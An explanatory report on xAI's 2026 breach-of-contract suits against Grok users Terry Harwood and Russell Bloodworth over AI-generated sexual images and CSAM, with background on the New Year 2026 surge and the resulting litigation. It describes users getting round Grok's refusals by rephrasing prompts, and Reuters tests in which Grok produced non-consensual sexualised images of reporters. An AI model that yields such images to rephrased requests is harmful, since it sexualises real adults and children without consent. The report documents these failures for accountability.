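# xAI's 2026 lawsuits against Grok users over AI-generated child sexual abuse material

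## What is Grok, and how did it come to be used for sexual images of real people?

On 14 July 2026 xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded, sued a user of its chatbot, Grok, in a federal court in Texas. xAI alleges that Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man who already faced criminal charges, got round Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of real children and adults. Within weeks it filed a similar suit against an Arkansas photographer. Over the same months victims, regulators and US states were pursuing xAI itself over similar images, in some cases in court. Much of the dispute over who is responsible for such images dates from a few weeks around New Year 2026, when Grok's account on the social network X posted millions of sexualised images.

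Musk launched Grok in late 2023. It answers questions in text and generates and edits images and video. People can use it through a standalone app, a website, or X (formerly Twitter), where Grok has a public account that answers users' posts. In January 2026, xAI both made Grok and owned X. The next month xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and in July it took the name SpaceXAI, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that in October Musk said the business would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". The company sued its users under the name xAI.

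Three terms recur in the lawsuits. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexually explicit images or video of a child, including those altered or generated from a real child's photograph. A non-consensual intimate image (NCII) is a sexual or nude image of a real person, authentic or generated, made or shared without their consent. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives companies' reports of suspected CSAM and passes them to police. Much of what Grok produced is borderline under these definitions, because an edit can sexualise a person without showing nudity. The Virginia Attorney General's announcement of the state's suit, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, therefore lists "other non-consensual sexualized images" separately from NCII and CSAM.

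### How an image model alters a photograph

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where people request sexual fakes, identifies text-to-image, image-to-image and video models as the technology used to make them. A text-to-image model learns from a large number of captioned pictures which visual patterns go with which words, and can then create a new picture from a written description. An image-to-image model also takes a photograph, and a single existing one is enough. It produces a new picture that fits both the photograph and the instruction, mostly keeping what the instruction doesn't mention, such as the face or background, and filling in the rest with whatever its training makes likely. The model invents a body, rather than revealing what was under the person's clothes, and joins it to the real face, so the person stays recognisable.

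A developer can put safeguards at several points. Before the model generates anything, a filter can check the instruction and the uploaded photograph and refuse the request. Such filters depend heavily on wording, and users rephrase their requests until one gets through, a practice known as jailbreaking. The developer can also leave sexual pictures out of the training data or train the model not to produce them. After generation, a second model can check the output for nudity or for the apparent age of the person shown, and withhold it. At the account level, the company can restrict a feature to users it can identify, suspend those who break the rules, and report suspected CSAM to NCMEC.

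xAI had narrowed its own choices here. It was selling nudity as a feature, so it could not simply build a model incapable of nudity, and it had to rely on the other checks to keep real people and children out. Virginia alleges that those checks were weak by design. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the state points to Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the chatbot's behaviour. Those instructions allegedly had Grok presume good intent and treat certain words for young people as not necessarily meaning a minor. Virginia also alleges that most major developers designed their products so that users could not make sexualised images with them at all.

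### From Spicy Mode to the New Year surge

In early August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator whose "Spicy" setting produced sexual content. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described widespread concern about a tool whose lack of guardrails seemed to be celebrated. xAI made it free to all users on 7 August, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), which asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Testing on 11 August found no Spicy option for uploaded photographs of real people, though the tool still made nude videos from pictures it had generated. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that joined the request, pointed out that this left a gap, because a generated picture can look like a specific person even if no one uploads a photograph.

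In August 2025, Grok Imagine distinguished between invented people and uploaded photographs. The distinction was probably never as clear on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind AI-generated nonconsensual intimate imagery, cites a May 2025 article from 404 Media that already described Grok digitally undressing women in public on X.

According to Virginia, image generation and editing became available to all X users in December 2025. Users could now ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and the account would post the result publicly. The practice spread within days. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, examined about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women.

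Musk joined in on 31 December by sharing a Grok-made picture of himself of the kind that users were requesting. (Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) gives the date as 1 January, a difference that time zones could explain.) *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, roughly fourteen times as many. Musk's example may have encouraged users, but it is hard to say how much of the increase he caused, since the feature was new and the trend had already begun.

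By 2 January the images included minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of xAI's acceptable use policy (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal*, 2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", but text on a chatbot's account is weak evidence of what its maker concedes.

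Musk held users responsible. He wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He had issued this warning by 3 January, though some accounts date it to 6 January. Rediff's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will* (2026) reported it on Sunday 4 January as a statement from the day before, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* reproduces a follow-up post from Musk, "We're not kidding", dated 3 January. X's safety account repeated the warning and, as Roboin reported, said its measures included removing content, permanently suspending accounts and cooperating with the authorities. Six months later, xAI took the same position in its lawsuit against Harwood.

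### How many images there were

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. On 22 January 2026 it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH drew 20,000 images at random from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X, and used AI to help classify them (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). It counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample (results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), and judged 101 of them likely to show children. Scaling both counts up to the full total gives 3,002,712 and 23,338.

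A sample of 20,000 is ample for the larger number, which chance shifts by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is much less certain. It rests on 101 pictures, each standing for about 231 on X, and chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age add to this uncertainty, and 20 of them in the sample would move the estimate by more than 4,600.

CCDH's estimate of 3 million "sexualised" images included people in sexual positions or situations, as well as people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH did not examine the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so the total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. It does not show how many subjects had refused consent, or how many images would meet a legal definition of CSAM. MLex's headline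 calls all 3 million "deepfakes", which the method does not support. Because an image of a child could count as sexualised without showing nudity, CCDH's figure also does not directly contradict Musk, who said on 14 January, according to Lawfare, that he was not aware of any naked underage images.

The estimate is too low in another respect, because it covers only what Grok posted in public and leaves out pictures that people made privately in the app or on the website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that works against CSAM online, found that people had used the standalone app to generate sexual imagery of children, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

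The New York Times separately reached an estimate of a similar order of magnitude to CCDH's. This matters because CCDH's long-running conflict with Musk could give readers a reason to doubt its number. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X; a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. For the Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women, which comes to at least 1.8 million over nine days. They cite research showing that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's total is far larger, though the comparison is loose because the forum's figure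 counts videos and Grok's includes much milder material.

A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), reports that 2% of the images depicted people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model made that judgement, the group includes 18-year-olds, and the percentage is of all images rather than only sexualised ones, so the figure is not directly comparable with CCDH's 101 in 20,000.

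### The January restrictions and the tests that followed

The first restriction limited image creation on X to paying users. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, and Engadget dates it to 9 January. DW reported that its stated purpose was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. The number of images then fell significantly. Virginia later alleged that the change merely made the remaining abuse profitable.

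On 14 January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These measures applied to all users, including subscribers. The team also announced a block on generating images of real people in such clothing in places where that is illegal. Press reports tended to merge the two. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) described the editing block as applying only where such edits are illegal, but the statement DW quotes applies the geographical limit to generating images.

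The block was not fully effective at first. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned multiple reports that users could still make the edits. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for the most revealing clothing but still produced somewhat more modest versions. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), the new safeguards stopped the obvious methods, but users could still get round them with creative prompts. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January. The January measures did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

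Reuters ran the most systematic of these early tests and published the results on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented scenarios in which the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the purpose was to degrade the person.

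On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. With so few prompts, the fall could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. Of the 24 prompts that yielded no such image across both rounds, only seven brought a message describing the request as inappropriate. Others got no response, a generic error or a picture of a different, apparently invented person. Some of those outcomes seem more consistent with a filter on the output than with a refusal based on consent, though Reuters could not always establish the cause.

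The reporters put identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined every time. The technology of January 2026 was therefore well able to refuse such requests. The reporters used only photographs of adults and asked for neither full nudity nor explicit sex acts, so the test is good evidence of how Grok handled consent but provides no evidence about CSAM. xAI did not address detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". In a suit filed on 23 November 2026, Virginia alleges that X's January statements about the restrictions were false or misleading, in part because users could still make non-consensual sexualised images through the app and the website.

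## What does xAI accuse Terry Harwood of, and what does it ask the court for?

xAI's complaint against Harwood is 12 pages long and opens with a screenshot of Musk's January warning to people who make illegal content with Grok. The company is apparently trying to follow through on that warning, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). It filed the complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Every claim that the press has described rests on contract. xAI says that Harwood accepted its terms of service, as it says every Grok user does, and then broke them. The terms incorporate an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

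### The alleged conduct

xAI alleges that Harwood "opened multiple xAI accounts using false identities", a passage that appears in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). There were two accounts, and he allegedly used them from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Over those ten weeks, xAI says, he uploaded non-sexual photographs of numerous adults and minors. He then asked Grok to sexualise the photographs, or to make new sexual images and videos of the same people.

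This period began before the New Year surge on X and ended five weeks after X announced its restrictions on 14 January. If Harwood accessed Grok through its app or website, as his use of xAI accounts suggests, those restrictions did not apply to him.

xAI does not claim that Grok is incapable of making such images. Its argument, in The Next Web's reading, is that the safeguards engaged and a determined user defeated them. Grok refused his requests on "numerous occasions", the company says, and he repeatedly sent altered versions until he got round the refusals. xAI calls these "misleading prompts", and it describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

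It is not clear that Harwood needed misleading prompts. Tech Brew found no evidence that he hacked Grok and called the nature of the safeguards "a little hazy". xAI describes a method of rephrasing a refused request until a version gets through, which takes more persistence than skill. He may not have needed deception at all to get sexualised images of adults, given how often Grok complied in Reuters' January tests. It is less clear how hard it was to produce the CSAM that xAI alleges.

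xAI's complaint alleges, among other breaches, that Harwood "manipulated Grok to create sexually explicit images of others without their consent" and "manipulated Grok to create CSAM", according to passages reproduced in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. It also accuses him of distributing such material. Press reports do not make it entirely clear whether xAI alleges that he succeeded in making CSAM or only tried. Brittain (2026), in the Reuters report *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, said first that xAI accuses him of using Grok to create CSAM, and later that he tried to generate explicit deepfakes of adults and minors.

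The circumvention allegation adds little to the contract claim. The terms prohibit users from making these images by any method, so xAI could win that claim without showing that Harwood circumvented anything. The allegation is probably more useful to xAI in the cases where it is the defendant. People who say Grok harmed them are suing to hold the company responsible, and The Next Web observed that the Harwood filing "produces a defendant who is not xAI" while those cases are pending.

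xAI takes a risk by telling it, though. A company's factual statements in a complaint generally bind it in that case, and its opponents in other cases can usually offer them as evidence. xAI has now told a federal court that a user got Grok to make CSAM. In January Musk had said that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because Musk spoke only of what he was aware of, and because Harwood's alleged use continued for five weeks after he spoke. But xAI would now find it hard to argue in any court that its safeguards had kept Grok from ever producing CSAM.

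### The criminal charges in South Carolina

The South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026) reports that investigators arrested Harwood on 26 February. That was eight days after the last use that xAI alleges. Attorney General Alan Wilson announced the arrest on 9 March, together with three unrelated arrests, which is why some accounts associate it with March.

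Harwood, then 67, faces three counts of second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor and five counts in the third degree. In South Carolina, the second-degree offence covers making or distributing CSAM, among other acts, and the third-degree offence covers possessing it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Investigators say he possessed and distributed CSAM. No reported court decision has established the distribution, though Engadget presented it as fact. Wilson stressed that all four men are presumed innocent.

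Investigators found Harwood through reports from NCMEC's CyberTipline, which takes tips from companies and the public. The South Carolina Attorney General did not say who sent the tips and did not mention Grok or AI. Techdirt cited the announcement as an example of arrests for making CSAM with Grok, which goes beyond what Wilson's office said. xAI could well have been the source, given the dates and the more than 73,000 reports it says it made to NCMEC in 2026. But some or all of the files behind the charges may have nothing to do with Grok.

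### What xAI must prove, and what it would gain

xAI has to prove its claims by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors need.

In Texas, a breach of contract claim requires a valid contract, performance by the party suing, a breach by the other party, and a loss caused by the breach. The contract may be a weak point because xAI must show that Harwood agreed to the terms. In August 2026, a California federal judge found that Grok's screens gave users too little notice of them, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. xAI must also connect Harwood to the accounts. Signing up under a false name does not free a person from a contract, but the account name then doesn't show who signed up, so xAI would need something like payment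 records, internet addresses or evidence from his devices.

The breach should be the easiest part to prove, because xAI presumably has the uploaded photographs, the prompts and the results. Its rules also explicitly prohibit users from undressing real people, depicting them pornographically, violating their privacy or sexualising children. xAI would still have to establish that the photographs showed real people, that the adults had not consented, and that some of the subjects were minors.

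Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, objects to this suit even though he has long argued that users rather than platforms should be liable for what users do. He objects partly because the suit's reasoning is not limited to crimes. He asks whether xAI, if it can sue Harwood for breaking its terms, can sue anyone who breaks any of them. Under contract law it probably can, and so can any other company with valid terms of service. Companies seldom do, because an ordinary breach causes no loss they could prove.

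xAI may have the same problem with Harwood. It says that he exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage", but a risk is not yet a loss. Courts are generally reluctant to award contract damages for harm to reputation, which is hard to measure. Here it would also be hard to trace to one man, since Grok had publicly posted millions of sexualised images weeks before anyone announced Harwood's arrest. The cost of investigating his accounts would be easier to prove, though it was probably modest.

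Brittain reported that xAI asks for an unspecified amount of damages. The amount still matters, because a federal court can normally hear a contract dispute like this one only if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. xAI can count the value of the other orders it wants towards that figure, and it may need to. Even a substantial award might be worth little if Harwood could not pay it.

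Suing for breach of contract has a clear advantage for xAI. In a negligence case, a Texas jury can divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm, and it might assign some to the company that built and promoted the tool. The Texas statute that allows this covers tort claims but not contract claims. Masnick criticized the complaint for omitting xAI's own role, but xAI had little reason to include it in a claim that Harwood broke his promises.

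xAI also wants a declaratory judgment, which is a ruling that states the parties' rights without itself ordering payment or action. In this case it would state that Harwood broke the terms of service, according to Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. xAI must show that there is a live dispute for the court to settle, and then essentially the same contract and breach as before. What it would not need to show is a loss. This makes the declaration a useful fallback: if the judge thought the damages too speculative, xAI could still leave with a formal finding against Harwood. The judge could also dismiss the request as a duplicate of the main claim.

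Tech Brew suggested that a win for xAI could set a precedent that users are responsible for how they use an AI system's built-in features. This seems too strong, because one trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and a declaration would bind only xAI and Harwood. The people in the photographs, who are not parties to the case, could still argue in their own suits that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, even if this court accepted that Harwood circumvented them.

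xAI wants Harwood to pay what it spends defending itself against any legal action his alleged victims might bring, Engadget reported. This is potentially its largest financial demand. xAI relies on an indemnification clause, a contract term in which one party promises to cover the other's losses and legal costs from specified claims. xAI's clause covers claims "arising out of or in any way related to" a person's use of Grok, the content they upload and the output they get. To collect, xAI would have to show that the clause is valid, that a particular victim's claim falls within it, and that its legal costs were reasonable. It is unclear whether a court would enforce such a broad promise against an individual user.

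Timing is another obstacle, because xAI wants Harwood to cover lawsuits that might never be filed. A judge could refuse to rule until there was an actual claim, or could declare now that Harwood must cover such claims and decide the amount later. xAI could then use that order to seek payment from Harwood each time one of his victims sued the company. The order would not prevent a victim from suing xAI or reduce what xAI owed her if she won, so its value to the company would depend on how much Harwood could pay.

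Finally, xAI asks for a permanent injunction to keep Harwood off Grok (Quartz, 2026). Under the Supreme Court's usual test, set out in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), xAI would have to show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money could not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. The last two should be easy, since Harwood has no strong interest in using Grok and the public has no interest in letting him. The first is harder, because the alleged use had ended almost five months before xAI sued. The company's best argument is probably that Harwood allegedly used false identities and so could come back under another name.

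xAI can already close a user's accounts without asking a judge. What an injunction adds is punishment: if Harwood returned to Grok, the court could hold him in contempt and fine or jail him. xAI would still have to recognise him first. Against someone who uses a false name, a court order has the same weakness as an account ban.

### How the criminal case affects the civil one

Harwood has reason to say as little as possible in the Texas case because prosecutors in South Carolina could use anything he said there. He faces a theoretical maximum of 80 years if he is convicted on all eight counts and serves the sentences consecutively. The Fifth Amendment lets him refuse to answer questions in a civil case when the answers might incriminate him. He would generally have to claim this right question by question. He could also claim it in his written answer to the complaint, where defendants normally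 must admit or deny each allegation.

In a criminal trial, the jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) that in civil cases the Constitution does not forbid drawing an unfavourable inference when a party refuses to testify in response to evidence against him. If xAI produced account records and Harwood declined to explain them, the court could conclude that his explanation would have hurt him. His silence would also deprive xAI of little evidence, because the Fifth Amendment protects him from having to testify but does not cover records the company already holds.

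The usual solution is a stay, an order that pauses the civil case until the criminal one is over. Harwood has no automatic right to one. Federal judges in Texas generally consider how far the two cases overlap, how far the prosecution has advanced, how delay would affect the plaintiff, how much the defendant would be burdened without a stay, and the interests of the court and the public. Harwood has a stronger case for a stay because he has already been charged, not merely investigated. xAI also has no obvious need for speed, since it can bar him from Grok in the meantime and its main financial demand concerns future lawsuits.

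It is unclear how much the criminal charges in South Carolina overlap with xAI's lawsuit in Texas. If the charges concern images that Harwood allegedly made with Grok, he could hardly defend himself in the lawsuit without discussing the evidence in the criminal case. If they concern unrelated files, the argument for a stay is weaker, though his lawyers could still worry that questions about his accounts and devices would lead into the criminal case.

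Harwood might also not respond to the suit. He has a lawyer in the criminal case, according to Maruf, but defendants in civil cases generally have no right to a lawyer at public expense. If he misses the deadline to respond, he will be in default, and the court can treat the complaint's factual allegations as admitted, except for the amount of damages. The court must still decide whether those facts support xAI's legal claims, and it can undo a default for good cause.

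A default judgment might be xAI's quickest way to win, but no one would have tested whether Harwood agreed to the terms, whether his prompts were misleading, or how well the safeguards worked. xAI could cite the judgment as proof that it holds users to account, but another court would have little reason to treat it as a considered ruling on who is responsible for Grok's output.

A conviction in South Carolina might prevent Harwood from disputing, in the Texas civil case, facts that the criminal court necessarily decided. This would help xAI only to the extent that those facts involved Grok. An acquittal would not defeat xAI's claims, because xAI needs less proof than the prosecutors and a person can break a contract without committing a crime.

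Harwood had made no public response to the suit by 16 July, according to The Next Web. The press appears not to have reported an answer, a stay, a default or a ruling between then and early December 2026. The case has probably moved forward, however, because the ordinary federal rules gave xAI 90 days, until 12 October, to formally deliver the complaint to Harwood, and gave him 21 days after delivery to respond. His response would have been due by 2 November at the latest, unless the court extended either period or he agreed to waive formal delivery, which gives a defendant more time. Routine filings rarely make the news, so the lack of coverage is weak evidence about what has happened in the case.

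### Was it the first lawsuit against a user?

News outlets differed on how new the suit was. Brittain called it "one of the first" by an AI company against a user for allegedly generating explicit material, and CNN's report was similarly cautious. Tech Brew said it was "likely the first time" an AI lab had sued a user over how they used its product. The Next Web's headline went furthest, calling it xAI's first lawsuit against a user.

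That headline is wrong, at least on xAI's own view of who its users are. In January 2026 the company sued Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, who says Grok made sexually explicit images of her without her consent. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) lists it as a contract case in the same Texas federal district, before Reed O'Connor, the judge who also has Harwood's case. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported in August that xAI alleges St. Clair broke the terms of service by suing it in New York. That claim depends on her having accepted the terms as a user. But xAI does not accuse her of misusing Grok, so the earlier suit does not contradict the narrower descriptions from Reuters and Tech Brew.

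Tech Brew calls Microsoft's 2024 suit the most similar case to date. Microsoft alleged that a cybercrime group had stolen API keys, the credentials that let software connect to a paid service, and used them to make harmful images with DALL-E, an image generator that Microsoft offered through its cloud platform. The images included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. xAI, by contrast, says that Harwood opened accounts and typed requests, as any customer could.

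"One of the first" is therefore the safest description, though Harwood's case seems to be the earliest known in which an AI developer sued an individual customer over images he allegedly made with the ordinary product.

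## Why did xAI sue a second user, and what did it demand by August 2026?

In late July 2026, about two weeks after suing Harwood, xAI sued Russell Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police had arrested him in June on suspicion of using Grok to turn photographs of children, including his clients, into CSAM. He has pleaded not guilty. The suit became widely known only in late August.

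The most likely reason for the second suit is that Arkansas families had begun suing xAI over the images. The company wants Bloodworth to cover its costs of defending against those lawsuits. It had made the same demand of Harwood, but none of his alleged victims was known to have sued at that point.

### The criminal case against Bloodworth

Bloodworth, 43, had photographed schools, churches, events and private clients around Bentonville for many years, according to Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the families. On 8 June the Bentonville police received a tip that someone was using Grok to generate CSAM. They linked the account to Bloodworth, searched his home on 10 June and arrested him, according to ThreatCluster's *Photographer Arrested for Generating CSAM Using AI*, an automated digest of news reports.

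It would be useful to know who sent that tip. If xAI sent it, the company could tell a court that its detection systems worked and led to an arrest. Otherwise, the families could ask why xAI had not noticed what the account was generating.

According to a second digest, ThreatCluster's *Photographer Charged with Creating Deepfake Child Porn in Arkansas* (2026), police found more than 1,700 explicit images and videos on Bloodworth's phone, many of which appeared to be photographs altered with Grok. Potts Law Firm, which was inviting other families to contact it, described "thousands of AI-generated images". That is probably too high, since the phone held fewer than 2,000 explicit files and only some appeared to come from Grok.

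The number of charges also varies between reports, mainly because it grew. At his arrest on 10 June, Bloodworth faced 101 counts, 100 for possessing CSAM and one for drug possession. By 22 July, local media were reporting more than 200 counts, some for creating deepfakes, under a new Arkansas law against using AI to make pornographic content without consent. Prosecutors may have charged the same images twice, once for possession and once for creation, which would roughly double the total.

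Both numbers, neither of which is a count of victims, were still being reported in late August. OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, gave more than 200 on 21 August, and Politico reported more than 100 a week later. Politico's figure is not wrong, but it seems to date from the arrest, and "more than 200" has been the better description of the case since July.

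Bloodworth entered his plea on 20 July and is free on bond under strict conditions. No court has decided whether he made the images.

### The families sue xAI, and xAI sues Bloodworth

On 16 July, two days after xAI sued Harwood, Potts Law Firm announced that it represented one affected family and was investigating civil claims. A week later it announced the first suit, which the parents of a girl identified as Jane Doe had filed in federal court in Little Rock (Potts Law Firm, 2026). They allege that Grok was used to turn real photographs of their daughter into sexually explicit images, and they are seeking damages for emotional distress, violations of privacy and other harms.

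Other families soon sued too. The firm announced a second suit on 30 July and said it expected to file more within days, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026). By 14 August, Potts Law Firm (2026) had filed its fourth, on behalf of a 16-year-old, the first boy among the children it represents. That case is in federal court in the Western District of Arkansas, so at least two courts are hearing the families' claims.

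xAI's own suit falls somewhere near the start of this sequence. A Russian news agency's summary of Politico's article, ПРАЙМ's *xAI требует от пользователей Grok оплатить судебные расходы, пишет Politico* (2026), dates it to late July and puts the Harwood suit about two weeks earlier. Two weeks after 14 July is 28 July, five days after the law firm announced the first family's suit. The family had therefore almost certainly sued first. The second family's suit could have come shortly before or after xAI's, and the fourth probably came later.

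This sequence fits the idea that xAI was responding to the families, as does the speed of the second suit. xAI sued Harwood almost 20 weeks after his arrest, but sued Bloodworth only about seven weeks after his. Some of that difference may be because xAI had just written a complaint against Harwood and could reuse much of it. It may also have planned from the start to sue any user whom police arrested over images made with Grok. Even so, xAI could have known since 16 July that claims from Arkansas were likely.

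The titles of the first and fourth family suits list X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X Corp. as defendants, but not Bloodworth. The obvious reason is that a photographer on bail could pay only a fraction of what xAI could. Jurisdiction may be another reason. If the families rely only on state law, they too need opponents from a different state to stay in federal court, and Bloodworth is presumably an Arkansas citizen like them. They could still sue him separately in state court.

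Whatever their reason, the families chose not to sue the user who, by their own account, asked for the images, so xAI and its affiliate are the only defendants in their case. xAI's suit against Bloodworth brings that user before a court, but not before the same jury.

xAI had a more ordinary way to do this. Under the federal rules, a defendant who thinks that someone else must cover its liability can bring that person into the existing case as a third-party defendant, and indemnification is a standard reason for doing so. xAI could have waited until it answered the first family's complaint and then added Bloodworth. One judge would have heard both disputes on the same evidence.

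A separate suit lets xAI start at once and present the dispute as a simple breach of contract, with no injured child on the other side. It also risks two courts reaching different conclusions about how the same images were created. xAI could still bring Bloodworth into the families' cases later.

### How the suit became known in August

Coverage of xAI's suit clustered about a month after the filing. The OECD's entry of 21 August mentioned it, PetaPixel ran a story on 24 August, and Politico's article on both user suits followed within days. According to ПРАЙМ, Politico called the strategy unusual and aggressive.

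Some of this coverage overstated what the suit could decide. A ruling that Bloodworth broke his contract, like one against Harwood, would not settle what xAI owes the children. Yet gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026), a short summary of PetaPixel's story, described xAI as arguing that Bloodworth "bears full legal responsibility" for the material. Schonauer (2026), in *Social News*, wrote only that xAI argues he is responsible. xAI may well believe that he bears full responsibility.

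### What xAI wants Bloodworth to pay

According to Politico, xAI wants both users to pay "all reasonable expenses" it incurs in defending against claims by their alleged victims, and to compensate it for harm to its reputation.

The first demand depends on a contract because in American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose, unless a statute or an agreement provides otherwise. xAI relies on its indemnification clause, as it does against Harwood. ПРАЙМ reports that Bloodworth allegedly broke the terms of X, while OECD refers to xAI's own terms. X and xAI have separate terms, so the difference could affect what he promised and to whom, although ПРАЙМ's wording may just be loose.

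These expenses would include lawyers' fees, expert witnesses and searching the company's records for evidence. Defending four federal suits to trial could plausibly cost millions of dollars, though some of the work would serve all four cases because the families presumably want much the same information about Grok's safeguards. A judge could use the word "reasonable" to cut the bill, but the total would still depend heavily on how hard xAI chose to fight the families.

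The demand that Politico describes concerns the cost of xAI's defence, which the company will have to bear even if it defeats every family's claim. Any damages a jury awarded Jane Doe against xAI would be a separate expense. An indemnification clause can cover both, and xAI's is broad enough that the company could try to claim both.

Bloodworth cannot control how many claims there will be. He photographed children at schools and churches over many years, and the police have asked his clients to report any concerns about their pictures. Potts Law Firm said in August that it was still talking to families and might file more suits. An order covering all of xAI's future expenses would commit him to paying an amount that nobody could estimate when the judge signed it.

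He is also unlikely to be able to pay it. Business insurance generally does not cover deliberate crimes, and he has a criminal defence to fund. The families may have a claim on the same assets, either by suing him or through an order to compensate victims if he is convicted. Any money xAI collected would then leave less for the children in the photographs. Since the sum could hardly matter to a company of xAI's size, I doubt the money is the main purpose of the suit.

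xAI's demand over harm to its reputation is somewhat easier to connect to Bloodworth than to Harwood. Reports of Bloodworth's arrest named Grok from the beginning, whereas the South Carolina Attorney General did not mention it when announcing Harwood's. But xAI would again have to separate the harm Bloodworth did from the effects of the January scandal, and now also from the effects of the families' suits. Some of the August publicity also came from xAI's own decision to sue Bloodworth.

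### How the two suits compare

| | Harwood | Bloodworth |
|---|---|---|
| Date of xAI's suit | 14 July 2026 | Late July 2026 |
| Arrest | 26 February 2026, South Carolina | 10 June 2026, Arkansas |
| Criminal charges | Eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor | 101 counts at arrest; more than 200 by 22 July |
| People in the photographs | Adults and minors | Minors, including clients |
| Alleged use of Grok | 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026 | Includes 22 April 2026 |
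| Grok's place in the criminal case | Not mentioned in the arrest announcement | The subject of the tip that led police to him |
| Victims' suits against xAI | None known when xAI sued | One almost certainly filed before xAI sued; four by 14 August |
| Main money demands | Cost of defending victims' claims; harm to reputation | The same |

The families' suits are the most important legal difference between the two cases. xAI's request against Harwood could fail as premature. That objection is much weaker in Bloodworth's case, at least for the first family, because that family had already sued and xAI would soon have bills to show. For the families who sued later, xAI's request still concerned future suits when it filed, although it could point to those suits by the time a judge considered the matter. The suits do not make the underlying promise any more enforceable.

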